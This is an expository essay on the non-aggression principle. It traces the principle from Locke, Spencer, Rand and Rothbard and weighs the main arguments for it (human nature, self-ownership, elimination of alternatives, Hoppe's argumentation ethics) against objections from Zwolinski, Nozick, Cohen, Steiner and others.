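# The non-aggression principle as a universal ethical principle: the arguments for it and the main objections

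## What the non-aggression principle says

The non-aggression principle is the rule that no one may initiate force, or the threat of it, against another's person or property. It allows force in response, so a person under attack may fight back and a theft victim may take back what was stolen. The principle is central to libertarianism, a political philosophy that gives priority to individual liberty and private property. Libertarians think much of what governments do violates both. They also call the principle the non-aggression axiom, the zero aggression principle or the NAP. Few people oppose it as a rule of thumb, but its defenders usually claim more. Many hold that it binds every person and every government without exception, and some hold that it is an objective moral truth that anyone can prove.

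### The principle and its forerunners

Murray Rothbard (1926–1995), an American economist who thought that people could do without the state, gave the principle its best-known modern wording. In *War, Peace, and the State* (1963), he set down as the basic axiom of libertarian theory that "no one may threaten or commit violence" against "another man's person or property". He added that the only legitimate target of violence is someone who is committing such violence, and that a reader could deduce the whole of libertarian theory from this rule. He did not argue for the axiom there. In a footnote, he wrote that most libertarians and even conservatives already knew and defended it, and that the harder task was to work out its implications. In *For a New Liberty* (1973), he defined aggression as starting "the use or threat of physical violence" and treated the word as a synonym for invasion.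 Some libertarians instead count any violation of rights as aggression, with or without physical force.

The English philosopher John Locke offered a similar rule nearly three centuries earlier. In *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that even without government, reason would teach people that "no one ought to harm another in his life, health, liberty, or possessions". Harm is a broader term than force, and Locke also held that people have a duty to preserve the rest of mankind as far as they can when their own survival is not at stake. He reasoned that human beings are God's workmanship and therefore God's property, so nobody may destroy himself or another person. Rothbard's axiom does not rely on God's ownership of people or include a duty to preserve others.

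Herbert Spencer, a Victorian philosopher and social theorist, defined the limits on action in terms of freedom, whereas Locke had defined them in terms of harm. Spencer's "law of equal freedom", in *Social Statics* (1851), holds that everyone "has freedom to do all that he wills" so long as he does not infringe "the equal freedom of any other man". He argued that God wills human happiness, that happiness comes from exercising one's faculties, and that exercising them requires liberty. Since this is true of everyone, he concluded, each person's liberty must be limited by the equal liberty of others. Spencer kept the law in almost the same words in his later *Principles of Ethics*, as an article on the economics website Econlib notes.

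Spencer also considered a ban on hurting people and turned it down. A Protestant in a Catholic country who keeps his hat on while a priest carries the consecrated bread past him gives real pain to the onlookers, yet Spencer thought that he does nothing wrong. A ban on causing pain would therefore forbid too much. Equal freedom, he admitted, forbids too little, because it permits harsh language and disgusting habits. He preferred the rule that forbids too little, on the ground that a supplementary rule could make up the shortfall. (John Stuart Mill, eight years later, went back to harm as the test.)

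Ayn Rand, the Russian-born American novelist who founded the philosophy of Objectivism, wrote the version closest to Rothbard's. In a passage quoted in the Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Retaliatory Force*, she wrote that "no man may initiate the use of physical force against others" and that force is right only in retaliation against those who began it. She explained that a robber seeks to gain wealth by killing his victim, whereas the victim grows no richer by killing the robber. A speech from her novel *Atlas Shrugged*, which appears on an Ayn Rand Institute course page, uses stronger language, describing anyone who initiates force, for whatever purpose, as a killer acting "on the premise of death".

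Wright (2019), in *The Place of the Non–Initiation of Force Principle in Ayn Rand’s Philosophy*, presents Rand's ban on initiating force as a conclusion from her ethics rather than a starting point. Her ethics begins with what a reasoning creature needs in order to live. Rand called the ban her basic political principle, but on Wright's reading it governs how individuals treat each other even outside any organised society. He avoids the name "non-aggression principle", the standard label for the core principle of libertarianism, and notes that Rand dissociated herself from the libertarian movement.

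### The parts of the rule

To define aggression against a person, most libertarians rely on self-ownership, the claim that each person has the same rights over their own body that an owner has over a thing. Locke had already written that "every man has a property in his own person". In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), Rothbard treats assault as an invasion of the victim's property in his own body. A knife attacker therefore commits aggression, while a surgeon who makes the same cut with the patient's consent does not.

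*Property* outside the body begins with homesteading, in which a person comes to own an unowned resource by being the first to use it. Locke argued that someone who gathers acorns mixes his labour with them and so makes them his, "at least where there is enough, and as good" for others. Rothbard also based ownership on labour but dropped Locke's condition about what is left for others. He still required actual use, so if Columbus had landed on an empty continent, he could have owned only the small part that he worked and could not have gained the rest by declaring it his. Owners can then transfer their property by exchange or gift.

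The word *initiate* distinguishes an attacker from a defender, even when both are doing the same physical things. The principle bans threats as well as physical attacks. In his account of Rand, Wright explains that a buyer secures the other party's agreement through the value of the money offered, whereas a mugger who says "your money or your life" secures it through the availability of force. The mugger is therefore using force even if he never touches anyone. Rand's list of forbidden acts also includes fraud and breach of contract, but not every serious wrong. An unfaithful spouse may cause more misery than a pickpocket, but on Wright's account the injured party can still walk away, unlike someone in a locked room.

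In response to aggression, Rothbard allowed defensive violence only against the aggressor himself. Locke held that everyone in the state of nature has a right to punish, but that punishment must be proportionate to the offence and serve only reparation and restraint. Nobody is obliged to respond with force. Rothbard remarked that even absolute pacifists concede a victim's right to defend himself and merely urge him not to use it.

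Philosophers distinguish between negative and positive duties. A negative duty is a duty to refrain from doing something to others, such as hitting them. A positive duty is a duty to do something for others, such as feeding or rescuing them. A duty of either kind may be enforceable, meaning that others may use force to make a person fulfil it, or it may merely be wrong to neglect. Under the non-aggression principle, the enforceable duties that people owe to strangers are all negative. A person can acquire enforceable positive duties, for instance by signing a contract, but does not owe them simply because somebody else is in need. Locke's duty to preserve mankind shows that a rule against harming people does not have to limit enforceable duties in this way.

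### A theft and its recovery

Libertarians class theft as aggression even when the thief touches no one. Suppose that Smith pockets Jones's watch while Jones is out of the room. Smith has taken Jones's property without his consent, and Reason's *Some Problems About Punishment and the Retaliatory Use of Force* describes the owner of a stolen watch as a victim of force for this reason. Jones then catches up with Smith in the street, seizes his arm and takes the watch back. Jones starts the only physical struggle, but on the libertarian reading he is defending himself and Smith is the aggressor. If the watch had been Smith's all along, Jones would be the aggressor. Critics therefore charge that the principle depends on a prior theory of property.

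Rothbard used a similar example, in which Smith steals from Jones, and set strict limits on how Jones may respond. Jones may chase Smith, and friends may help him or pay for the pursuit. He may not fire into a crowd to stop Smith, force passers-by to join the pursuit or steal from a third party to finance it. If he does, he becomes a criminal too, possibly a worse one than Smith. Even if Smith was starving or stole for his family, Jones had every right to resist, though a court might go easier on Smith.

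Libertarians apply the same rule to government officials as to private individuals. In *For a New Liberty*, Rothbard inferred that taxation is robbery, that conscription is slavery, and that "victimless crimes" such as prostitution are not crimes. He also held that majority support for a practice does not change what it is. Rand differed from Rothbard in wanting a government, but Wright notes that she too condemned economic regulation and redistribution.

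### A theory of just force or a complete morality

People make two different claims for the principle. The more modest one is that it determines when force is just. Rothbard (1980) took this view in *Myth and Truth about Libertarianism*, where he described libertarianism as a theory of "the proper role of violence in social life", which is only part of morality. He thought that what people do with their freedom was vital, but a question for other theories. Libertarians include both hedonists and devout believers, who can accept the same account of force.

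Spencer had divided the subject in much the same way. He distinguished justice, which meant keeping to the law of equal freedom, from "negative beneficence", which is avoiding conduct that makes others unhappy, and "positive beneficence", which is taking pleasure in their happiness. He wrote that a creditor who demands the last farthing from a miserable debtor is within his rights, though we condemn him all the same. Spencer argued for leaving the creditor alone because whoever enforces kindness must take a greater liberty than he leaves to the person he is forcing, and so must break the primary law to uphold a secondary one. That argument depends on the premise that kindness is always secondary, which a believer in enforceable positive duties would deny. Rand's ethics also covers much more than force. Its virtues include rationality and productiveness, and a person could fail at both without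 hurting anyone.

The bolder claim is that non-aggression is the whole of morality. Rothbard reported that some libertarians recognise no moral requirement except respect for rights. Stefan Molyneux, a Canadian writer and podcaster, comes close to this position with his theory of universally preferable behaviour, meaning conduct that can be consistently required of everyone. According to Mises Wiki's *Universally Preferable Behaviour*, he calls conduct "good" only if it is both universally preferable and enforceable through violence. Politeness and punctuality are universally preferable but unenforceable, so he classes them as aesthetics. On this view, Spencer's creditor would be doing nothing evil, since nobody may force him to relent.

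Objectors need to know which of these claims they are disputing. The complaint that the principle has no room for gratitude or mercy counts against it as a complete morality, but not against Rothbard's theory of just force. A convincing example of a duty to help that others may rightly enforce would count against both.

### Four senses of "universal"

When defenders call the principle universal, they may mean that it applies to everyone, that nothing ever outweighs it, that it can be proved to any reasoner, or that people everywhere accept it. These claims are independent, and much confusion in the debate comes from treating them as interchangeable.

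The non-aggression principle is meant to apply to everyone. In *The Ethics of Liberty*, Rothbard required any valid ethic to hold for all people at any time and place. On this ground he rejected a natural right of the Hohenzollerns, the old Prussian royal family, to rule. He also rejected a natural right to three square meals a day, because in many times and places there has not been enough food for everyone. He concluded that only his own rules of ownership pass the test. But a rule that people must save a life whenever they can do so with trivial sacrifice also covers every person in every age, and it never demands the impossible. Universal scope therefore rules out royal privilege but does not establish non-aggression over other rules that treat everyone alike.

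Rothbard called the ban on aggression absolute, and held that a man who attacks an innocent person to escape someone else's attack is a criminal. Philosophers call such a rule a side constraint, which is a limit on what a person may do that holds even when crossing it would reduce the total number of violations. On a weaker view, there is only a presumption against aggression, which a strong enough reason can outweigh. Such a rule can still bind everyone, as the duty to keep promises does. To support the absolute view, Rothbard imagined a society that believes redheads are agents of the Devil and gets great pleasure from executing the few it has. He argued that no amount of public pleasure could justify the killings. Most readers will agree, but so will people who hold the weaker view, since pleasure is a very poor reason to execute someone. The example doesn't settle whether a small act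 of aggression is wrong when the alternative is a disaster.

The label "axiom" can suggest that the principle needs no proof, or already has one. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason says an axiom may be either a self-evident truth or the foundation of a particular system, supported by something outside that system. Newton, for example, called his laws of motion axioms but based them on observation. Many proponents call the principle an axiom only in this second sense. Rothbard wrote that some libertarians base it on feeling, some on good consequences and some, including him, on natural rights. He granted that an appeal to feeling could scarcely convince anyone who did not share the feeling. Proving the principle to any reasoner would take far more than sincere belief in it, or even its being true.

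Whether people accept the principle is, finally, a factual question about what they believe. An Econlib guide to Rothbard's book describes it as one of the first rules children learn: the kid who punches first is in the wrong, and you mustn't take other people's things. On this account, libertarians differ from others in holding governments to the rule. But people who agree that children should follow it may not agree that it applies to taxation, and children also learn to share. Spencer conceded that many people, including Aristotle, had rejected his law, but replied that arithmetic is no less true for those who cannot count. That reply is fair, but by the same reasoning, widespread agreement would not establish a moral principle either.

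Different kinds of argument therefore bear on different senses of "universal". Arguments from human nature, if they succeed, support a rule for every being with that nature. Testing whether everyone could follow a rule also bears on whom the rule covers. The argument that no one can deny the principle without self-contradiction is meant to prove it to any reasoner. Judgements about particular cases can support the principle, but they most threaten the claim that nothing outweighs it, because a single convincing exception would defeat that claim. Evidence of good consequences supports a strong presumption against aggression more easily than an absolute ban, since consequences vary with circumstances. Surveys and experiments can measure how widely people accept the principle, but not whether those people are right.

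## Arguments from human nature and self-ownership

Ayn Rand and Murray Rothbard tried to derive the non-aggression principle from facts about human beings. They belong to the natural-rights tradition, in which people hold certain rights because of what they are, whether or not any government recognises them. Rand argued that people survive by using their reason and that force stops them from using it. Rothbard argued that each person by nature owns their own body. Most criticism of these arguments concerns the step from a description of human life to a claim about what others may not do.

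### Rand's argument from reason

Rand (1963), in *Man's Rights*, described rights as "conditions of existence required by man's nature for his proper survival". Together with Wright's account of her ethics, the essay yields an argument in six steps:

1. A living thing must act in particular ways to stay alive, and what is good for it is what sustains its life.
2. Human beings survive by reason. They lack the instincts that guide animals, so they have to think, choose goals and produce what they need.
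3. To live in this way, a person must be free to act on their own judgement and keep what they produce. Everyone therefore has a right to that freedom.
4. Physical force, or the threat of it, makes its victims act against their own judgement and so attacks their means of survival.
5. People who live by force also harm themselves, because they depend on the thinking and production that they are undermining.
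6. So no one may initiate physical force.

Rand had to include the attacker's own interests because she was an ethical egoist, who took each person's own life as the standard for that person's conduct. On her view, showing that force is bad for its victims would not give anyone else a reason to refrain from it.

To connect value with life, Rand imagined an indestructible robot. She argued that nothing could be good or bad for it, since nothing could help or harm it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010), this shows only that an indestructible thing has no values, and real robots can break. In *From Defiant Egoist to Submissive Citizen*, Long (2020) defends Rand on this point, observing that a pebble that rolls off a roof has neither succeeded nor failed at anything, whereas salt water really is bad for a geranium.

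Long's comparison makes it plausible that living things have a good of their own, but survival need not be the highest part of it. Many animals risk their lives for their young, and several of Rand's heroes risk theirs for what makes life worth living. Rand also held that nobody has a duty to stay alive, so morality guides only those who choose to live. That makes it hard to explain what a suicide bomber does wrong, since he has chosen to die. His victims still have their rights, and a universal non-aggression principle has to bind him too.

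In *Debate*, Hicks and Matt Zwolinski, a libertarian philosopher at the University of San Diego, disagreed about whether needing freedom gives people a right to it. Zwolinski noticed that Rand first writes that "it is right for him to use his mind" and then concludes that "he has a right to live as a rational being". To call an action right is to judge the person who does it, whereas a right is a claim on other people. It may be right for a chess player to try to win, but her opponent has no duty to let her.

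Stephen Hicks, a philosopher who defends Rand, replied that other people have the same needs as oneself, and that a rational person can see that everyone does better when everyone respects the same principles. This is a good reason to want the rule, but a weaker reason to follow it every time. Someone who benefits from other people's honesty can still gain by stealing a lost wallet, lying on a job application or dropping litter on someone's land, to use Zwolinski's examples. Hicks also described Rand's rights as principles to apply with practical wisdom, and denied that they were "contextless absolutes".

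Rand's claim about what force does to the mind is partly true. A mugging victim who hands over his wallet has usually reasoned well, but the threat stops him from doing what he would otherwise have judged best. Other hardships do the same. Long points out that someone frantically working out how to pay a tax bill seems no more distracted than someone frantically working out how to pay the rent. So interference with thought can't distinguish force from other misfortunes.

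The libertarian philosopher Eric Mack objected to the claim that force harms those who use it, arguing that a careful predator could steal selectively and leave his victims able and willing to go on producing. Wright replies that people who live by force cannot stay careful, because they avoid persuasion and rational thought in general. He also argues that it begs the question to assume that stolen goods benefit the thief, since on Rand's view the value of a thing depends partly on how a person gets it. But assuming that they don't benefit him begs the question too. Wright's claim that predators cannot stay careful would need evidence, and dictators such as Stalin and Mao stayed alive and in power for decades.

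Rothbard similarly argued that parasitism cannot be a universal ethic, because parasites need producers to feed on. A critic quoted on the blog Check Your Premises found this kind of reasoning hard to state precisely. Dentists also depend on others doing different work, such as growing food, yet dentistry is not wrong. The objection to parasitism must therefore be that it takes from people without their consent, and whether that is wrong is the point in dispute.

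Long thinks that egoists like Rand face a dilemma. If the goal is to stay alive, then respecting others is a strategy, which a sensible person drops when it fails. If the goal is a fully human life that includes treating others well, then respect is essential to it, but Rand's argument about staying alive doesn't establish that goal. Long's own solution is that some lives are more fully human than others. He argues that reason explains more about human beings than their other capacities do, so a life of persuasion is more human than a life of intimidation, and everyone has reason to prefer it.

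Even if Long is right, it seems a mistake to explain the wrong of aggression by the harm to the aggressor rather than to the victim. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone spitefully steps on another person's gouty toes. An egoist has to say that this is wrong because spite is bad for the person who feels it, yet the act would not be spiteful if it did not hurt the victim. Cato Unbound's *Neither Stoicist Nor Putnam-Wittgensteinian* (2010) reports that the philosopher Michael Huemer advised keeping Rand's ban on force and discarding her egoism. Her observations support a presumption against aggression, because people need wide freedom to think and plan. They don't show that this need outweighs every other, or that a person's need for food could never justify a claim on others. Rand dismissed such claims by asking "At whose expense?", but that question is decisive only if the people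 who would pay already have an absolute right to what they hold.

### Rothbard's argument from control

Rothbard wanted to prove that people own themselves. In Mises Daily's *A Crusoe Social Philosophy*, which comes from his 1982 book, he imagines Robinson Crusoe landing on an island with amnesia. Crusoe has to discover everything about his situation, including what he owns. The argument then runs as follows:

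1. Crusoe finds that his mind commands his body.
2. To command something in this way is to be its natural owner.
3. So Crusoe owns his body, and so does everyone else.
4. Owners may exclude others from what they own, so nobody may attack or use another person's body without consent.

Zwolinski objected in *Reading The Ethics of Liberty, Part 3* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2012) that control is not ownership. A thief controls a stolen purse, but it still belongs to his victim. Owning something means having a right to control it, which is a claim against other people. Crusoe has no one to hold such a claim against, so studying him can reveal only what he controls.

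Thirteen years later, Walter Block, an economist and follower of Rothbard, responded to the example in *Contra Matt Zwolinski on Murray Rothbard on Ownership and Property* (Block, 2025). He argued that the thief owns the purse *de facto*, because he has it and can keep others away from it, but not *de jure* (by right), and he accused Zwolinski of confusing facts with norms. Zwolinski replied in *Freedom, Property, and Self-ownership in Rothbardian Libertarianism* (Zwolinski, 2026) that this distinction concedes his point, because Crusoe's command of his body makes him its owner in fact, but only ownership by right could make it wrong to attack him.

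Zwolinski's objection still holds, and Rothbard's writing supports it. In the chapter on property and crime, Rothbard says that a stolen watch is under the thief's "control and de facto ownership", although it rightfully belongs to the victim.

A defender could reply that a person's control over their own body is special. I can raise my arm directly, whereas anyone else who wants it raised has to persuade, threaten or push me. Rothbard made a related point about slavery: people can sell their labour but cannot hand over their will, because they may later change their minds. Such control gives some reason to put each person in charge of their own body, but it doesn't settle how far that authority extends, for instance whether it includes a right to sell a kidney. Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a student of Rothbard's work, later tried to establish a right of self-ownership by arguing that nobody can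 deny it without contradicting themselves.

### The argument from three options

Rothbard also argued by elimination. A contributor to Power & Market, a Mises Institute blog, considers this his strongest argument:

1. Either all people fully own their own bodies, or everyone owns an equal share of everyone, or some people own others.
2. It is unacceptable for some people to own others, because the owners would live under one rule and everyone else under another.
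3. It is unacceptable for everyone to own an equal share of everyone, because nobody could act without everybody else's permission and the human race would die out.
4. So all people fully own their own bodies.

In his introduction to *The Ethics of Liberty*, Hoppe reduces the case to two people, A and B. If B owns A, B is an exploiter and A is a slave. If they own each other jointly, neither can even give permission, because speaking would use vocal cords that he does not solely own.

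Almost everyone rejects slavery, with or without this argument. But a universality test that excludes royal privilege still allows some hierarchies. For example, a rule that the wisest shall govern applies the same standard to everyone. Rejecting that rule requires believing that wisdom gives nobody the right to command others, and that belief does not follow from the demand for universality.

The case against equal shares is also weaker than it looks. Co-owners rarely vote on each act. Members of a housing co-operative adopt standing rules that let anyone cook or sleep without asking, and joint owners of humanity could do the same. Hoppe's puzzle about vocal cords arises only if everything is forbidden until somebody permits it. Equal ownership of people would still be frightening, since a majority could vote to use someone's body, but this is a moral objection and doesn't show that the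 system is impossible.

The philosopher George Mavrodes proposed a fourth option, that nobody owns anybody. Rothbard answered in a footnote that ownership means control, so in such a world no one could do anything and humanity would vanish. This reply again confuses control with a right to control. People would still control their limbs if nobody had property rights in them. On Rothbard's own theory, Crusoe needs no one's permission to pick berries that nobody owns. People might also have rights against assault that are not property rights.

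Zwolinski's main objection, in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Reading The Ethics of Liberty, Part 4*, is that ownership comes in many forms. Landowners differ in whether they have rights to the minerals below or the airspace above, and in whether they must let a neighbour cross to reach the sea. People could likewise have extensive rights over their bodies but still owe help in dire emergencies, be free to work as they please but not to sell their organs, or lack a right to the full market value of their labour. All these arrangements fall short of full self-ownership without being slavery or communal ownership.

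Block compared this objection to rejecting the distinction between left-handed and right-handed people because some people are ambidextrous, or rejecting blue and yellow because they mix to make green. Zwolinski replied in 2026 that such categories are fine for sorting things but not for arguing by elimination. Suppose someone argues that everyone is either left-handed or right-handed, that being left-handed is unacceptable, and that everyone must therefore be right-handed. A single ambidextrous person refutes the argument. Rothbard was also arguing by elimination, so his list of options had to be complete.

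Block also tried to fit the intermediate cases into the list. He supposed that each of us owns 99 per cent of ourselves and everyone else owns the other 1 per cent, and he treated this as equal ownership with different figures. He conceded that this arrangement would not kill everyone if people could still eat without permission, so Rothbard's reason for rejecting equal shares does not apply to it. Block added that in an ordinary partnership the majority owner makes every decision and the minority takes its share of the profits, whereas an emergency duty would let the minority overrule the majority.

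His own comparison shows why percentages describe rights poorly. An ordinary partnership split 99 to 1 would leave people in complete control of their bodies and cost them 1 per cent of their earnings, much like a small income tax. An emergency duty, by contrast, might require nothing of most people in a typical year and a great deal of a few. Zwolinski likewise says that the structure of the rights matters at least as much as the percentages. Block's further objection, that somebody is always in dire need, counts against one version of an emergency duty but does not show that Rothbard's list is complete.

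Block was right that showing an intermediate arrangement is possible does not justify it, and he reasonably asked why anyone should have even a 1 per cent claim on a stranger. Zwolinski had accepted this point in 2012, when he wrote that every position, including Rothbard's, needs its own moral argument. Block also suggested that full self-ownership might be the one correct answer, which is possible, but Rothbard's argument by elimination would not have proved it.

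Mack, in *Individualism and Libertarian Rights*, denies that libertarian rights are self-evident. *A Natural Rights Case for Libertarianism* starts from the separate value of each individual's life and argues that, because each person has reason to pursue their own well-being, each also has a right not to be subordinated to the ends of others. This argument explains the wrong done to victims better than Rand's egoism does, but it still has to show why my reason to pursue my own good gives you a duty. Lowe (2018) objects in *The deep error of political libertarianism* that the idea of self-ownership gives choice too much importance compared with other valuable human capacities.

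### From owning oneself to owning things

Self-ownership alone would forbid assault but not theft. To extend the argument to possessions, Rothbard applied his three options to a sculptor who has just shaped some clay. Either the sculptor owns the statue, or some other group may seize it, or everyone in the world owns an equal share. He thought few people would deny that it is unjust to take the statue from the sculptor, who has made it an extension of his own personality. He argued that farmers and settlers, like the sculptor, do not create matter but transform it, so they own the land they work.

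The sculptor example is persuasive partly because Rothbard sets aside the question of who owned the clay. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that mixing labour with a thing was enough to make it one's own. He asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has merely wasted the juice. Working on land may entitle a person to the value that the work adds, but it is harder to see why it entitles them to permanent ownership of the land itself.

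In his debate with Hicks, Zwolinski pointed out that whoever fences an unowned field deprives everyone else of the freedom to use it, and uses violence if necessary to keep them out. Hicks replied that nobody had a claim to the field beforehand, because unowned land is different from land that everyone owns in common. The distinction is fair, but people can still lose the freedom to use land they never owned. Before the fence went up, anyone could walk across the field without wronging anybody.

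Locke's answer was his proviso, the condition that people who take land must leave enough for others. Nozick saw that a strict reading might forbid all permanent ownership. Suppose Zoe is the first person to find no land left. Yusuf, who took the last plot, left her without enough, so he was not entitled to take it. But then Xavier, who took the plot before that, left Yusuf with nothing he could rightfully take, so Xavier was not entitled to his plot either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier settler, back to the first.

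Nozick therefore adopted a weaker proviso, under which an appropriation is legitimate if it leaves nobody worse off than if the thing had stayed unowned and open to use. Losing the chance to claim land for oneself doesn't count as being worse off, and the benefits of a productive economy can make up for losing the use of what was appropriated. The proviso still forbids taking the only water hole in a desert and charging whatever one likes. It also forbids the owner of one water hole from charging whatever they like if all the others unexpectedly dry up.

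Rothbard relied on actual use, instead of a proviso, to limit what a person can claim. According to a review in Mises Daily, which follows Rothbard, the first of several shipwrecked sailors to reach an island would own only the part he settled, so he could not keep the others off the rest. Rothbard thought that even someone who walked all the way round a continent would own only the boundary. This rule excludes extravagant claims, but it does not help the other sailors if the island is small enough for one man to cultivate, or if the part he settles contains the only spring.

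G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) that Nozick's proviso is still too easy to satisfy. Suppose A and B both live off common land. A takes it all and offers B a job that pays slightly more than B used to gather. B is no worse off materially, so the proviso permits this. But B now has to take A's orders, and might have been much better off if B had taken the land first or they had divided it. Nozick compares A's ownership only with leaving the land unowned, and Cohen saw no good reason to ignore the other possibilities.

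Cohen also asked why the world should begin as unowned rather than jointly owned. He imagined Able, who can produce food, and Infirm, who cannot. If they jointly own the land, Able must bargain with Infirm before using it, even though each owns himself. Libertarians may object that Able's self-ownership is then worth very little. Cohen replied that a worker with no property, who must find an employer or starve, is in much the same position.

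Hillel Steiner, a political philosopher at Manchester, accepted full self-ownership but rejected Rothbard's account of land. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), he argued that each person has a right to an equal share of the value of natural resources, so anyone who takes more owes compensation to those who have less. Rothbard had dismissed such ideas by asking why a newborn baby in Pakistan should have a claim to a wheat field in Iowa. Steiner replies that the baby has a claim only to a share in the value of the unimproved land, not to the wheat or the farmer's improvements. Rothbard also argued that nobody owned the land before the homesteader, because nobody used or controlled it. Even if that is true, it does not follow that the homesteader may take the land without owing anything to others.

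The disagreement changes who counts as the aggressor under the non-aggression principle. On Steiner's view, a tax on land value can recover what landowners owe, and an owner who resists is withholding other people's property, whereas on Rothbard's view the tax collector is a robber. Both men accept that people own themselves, so accepting self-ownership does not settle the disagreement.

### Infants, people with cognitive disabilities and animals

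Rand and Rothbard ground rights in rational self-direction, but newborn babies cannot yet direct their lives by reason, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will. Rothbard's argument from control has an equally awkward result. It seems to give a dog, which controls its legs, a stronger claim to self-ownership than a completely paralysed adult, who controls very little of their body.

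Steiner pointed out that if people own whatever they make from their own bodies and property, parents seem to own their children, and then nobody begins life as a self-owner. He answered that a child is made partly from genetic information, a natural resource the parents did not create. Rothbard argued instead, in *The Ethics of Liberty*, that a baby has a right to own itself from birth because it is a separate being and a potential adult. In his view, parents are only trustees, who may bring up the child but not injure it, and the child gains full control of its own life by leaving home.

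The appeal to potential is hard to reconcile with the rest of Rothbard's theory. In that theory, someone who could settle a field does not own it until they work it, so it is unclear why someone who could become self-directing already owns themselves. A baby also has a strong interest in reaching adulthood unharmed, which may be a better reason to protect it, but that reason does not rely on self-ownership.

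Rothbard denied that animals have rights. He approved of the quip that we will recognise their rights when they petition for them, and he added that babies cannot petition either but will grow into adults who can. This answer does not cover people with a lifelong disability that prevents them from petitioning. Rothbard could appeal to species membership here. In a 1974 passage quoted in a Mises Institute article, he attributes self-ownership to each person "by virtue of his (or her) being a human being". But he then explains the right by saying that each individual must use their mind to choose ends and survive, which is not true of everyone the right is meant to protect.

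Rothbard also allowed that Martians would have rights if they were rational, conscious and able to cooperate with us. So rights must depend on a being's capacities rather than its species. A human being who permanently lacks those capacities would then have no rights, a conclusion he did not draw and few libertarians would accept. Basing rights on the ability to suffer would protect that person, but it would also protect many animals.

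## Arguments that to deny the principle is to contradict oneself

Rand and Rothbard had to get from facts about human beings to a rule about how others must treat them. Hans-Hermann Hoppe thought he could justify the rule differently. He claimed that people who argue against self-ownership accept it simply by arguing. If so, nobody can make a consistent case against the non-aggression principle. Rothbard wrote that this proof made his own natural-rights position "seem almost wimpy in comparison". Other libertarians were less impressed, and Murphy and Callahan (2006) recall in *Hans-Hermann Hoppe's Argumentation Ethic* that one contributor to a 1988 symposium in *Liberty* magazine called it "one muddle after another".

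### Performative contradiction

A statement is a performative contradiction when its content conflicts with what making the statement presupposes. Murphy and Callahan give the example "Bill Clinton is dead", which a journalist could say without contradiction but Clinton could not, because he has to be alive to say anything. Eabrasu (2009), in *A Reply to the Current Critiques Formulated Against Hoppe's Argumentation Ethics*, traces this kind of argument to Aristotle, who used it to defend the law of non-contradiction. To deny that law, a person has to say something definite, which relies on the law. Aristotle added that a person who says nothing is like a vegetable and needs no answer.

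Clinton's sentence is false whenever he says it, because speaking requires being alive. But people also assume things that are untrue. A barrister addressing a jury has to assume that the jurors are open to persuasion, and it would be absurd for her to tell them that they are not, yet they may already have made up their minds. To prove a moral principle in this way, one must therefore show that its opponents could not speak at all unless it were true, and not merely that they assume it.

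### Hoppe's argumentation ethics

Hoppe adapted his method from the German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas, his doctoral supervisor. In *The Ethics of Argumentation*, Hoppe (2016) names Apel as the more important influence. According to *The Libertarian Argumentation Ethics, the Transcendental Pragmatics of Language* (Slenzok, 2022), Apel's theory is that to call something true is to claim that every rational being could accept it. Anyone who makes such a claim takes on a duty to defend it with reasons, and that duty brings moral norms with it, such as treating other arguers as equals.

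Hoppe's own argument runs as follows:

1. People can justify a claim, including a moral one, only by arguing for it. Anyone who denies this has to argue for the denial.
2. To argue for a norm is to offer reasons that everyone could accept. The norm must therefore apply to everyone alike, which rules out "I can hit you, but you cannot hit me".
3. Arguing is something that people do with their bodies, so each party must have exclusive control of their own.
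4. Arguing is also peaceful. The parties may agree on nothing except that they disagree, but they are trying to settle the matter without force. Each therefore recognises the other's right to control their own body.
5. So anyone who argues against self-ownership contradicts themselves.
6. People must stay alive to argue, and for that they need food and somewhere to stand. They must therefore be able to acquire things that nobody owns, and only first use can give them a rightful title.

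Hoppe admitted that the second step, which requires a rule to apply to everyone alike, excludes very little. A rule that fines everyone who stays sober on Sundays meets this requirement, and so does a rule that punishes everyone who drinks. The later steps therefore have to exclude most of the rules that conflict with the non-aggression principle. Molyneux also claims that debate presupposes universal standards.

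Kinsella (2002), in *Defending Argumentation Ethics*, fills in the step about first use. He says property rules exist to prevent conflict, so they need a link between owner and thing that everyone can see. If people could acquire things by declaring ownership, everybody could claim everything. If latecomers could take things from the first user, force would decide who owned them. This is a good case for having clear rules of ownership, but first use is not the only clear rule. A public register that assigned plots of land by lot would also let everyone see who owned what.

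The appeal to survival raises another difficulty. The libertarian philosopher Roderick Long pointed out that a starving man cannot go on arguing unless somebody feeds him, so his rich opponent seems committed to feeding him. Block (2011), in *Rejoinder to Murphy and Callahan on Hoppe's Argumentation Ethics*, answered that a rich man who gives nothing need not say anything, and so need not contradict himself. But a robber can keep quiet too, so by the same reasoning he need not contradict himself either.

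Apel and Habermas reached different political conclusions from the same starting point, with Apel favouring some form of socialism and Habermas social democracy. Hoppe thought that they had overlooked scarcity. Slenzok gives the example of two patients who each have a right to health care when there is only one ventilator, so that everyone has an impossible duty to give it to both. This counts against an unlimited right to treatment, but a hospital can decide who gets the ventilator by treating the sickest patient first. Scarcity creates a need for such rules, but it doesn't show that they must be libertarian.

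Slenzok, who is sympathetic to Hoppe, also finds a gap in the first step. Someone could argue that certain truths need no argument, and the fact that they argued for this claim would not show that every claim needs arguing. Slenzok fills the gap with Apel's theory that truth is what an unlimited community of inquirers could agree on. Hoppe's proof then depends on a disputed theory of truth, and someone who rejects that theory can reject the proof without contradiction.

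### How much of the body, for how long, and whose

Murphy and Callahan, themselves libertarians, argued that Hoppe's method would prove too little even if it worked. Arguing requires a brain and some way of communicating, but not working legs, as the physicist Stephen Hawking showed, or a second kidney. Someone could therefore hold, without contradiction, that the state may force healthy people to give a kidney to the sick.

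Block replied that if you cut off your opponent's foot, the pain would shut down his brain and end the debate. That is no doubt true, but it doesn't cover a surgeon removing his kidney under anaesthetic a week later. Hoppe, quoted by Kinsella, replies that the critics confuse the physiology of arguing with its logic. He holds that whichever organs we use to argue, each of us has to treat the other as a separate person with a separate body. Eabrasu adds that Hoppe defines self-ownership as covering the whole body of any being capable of argument.

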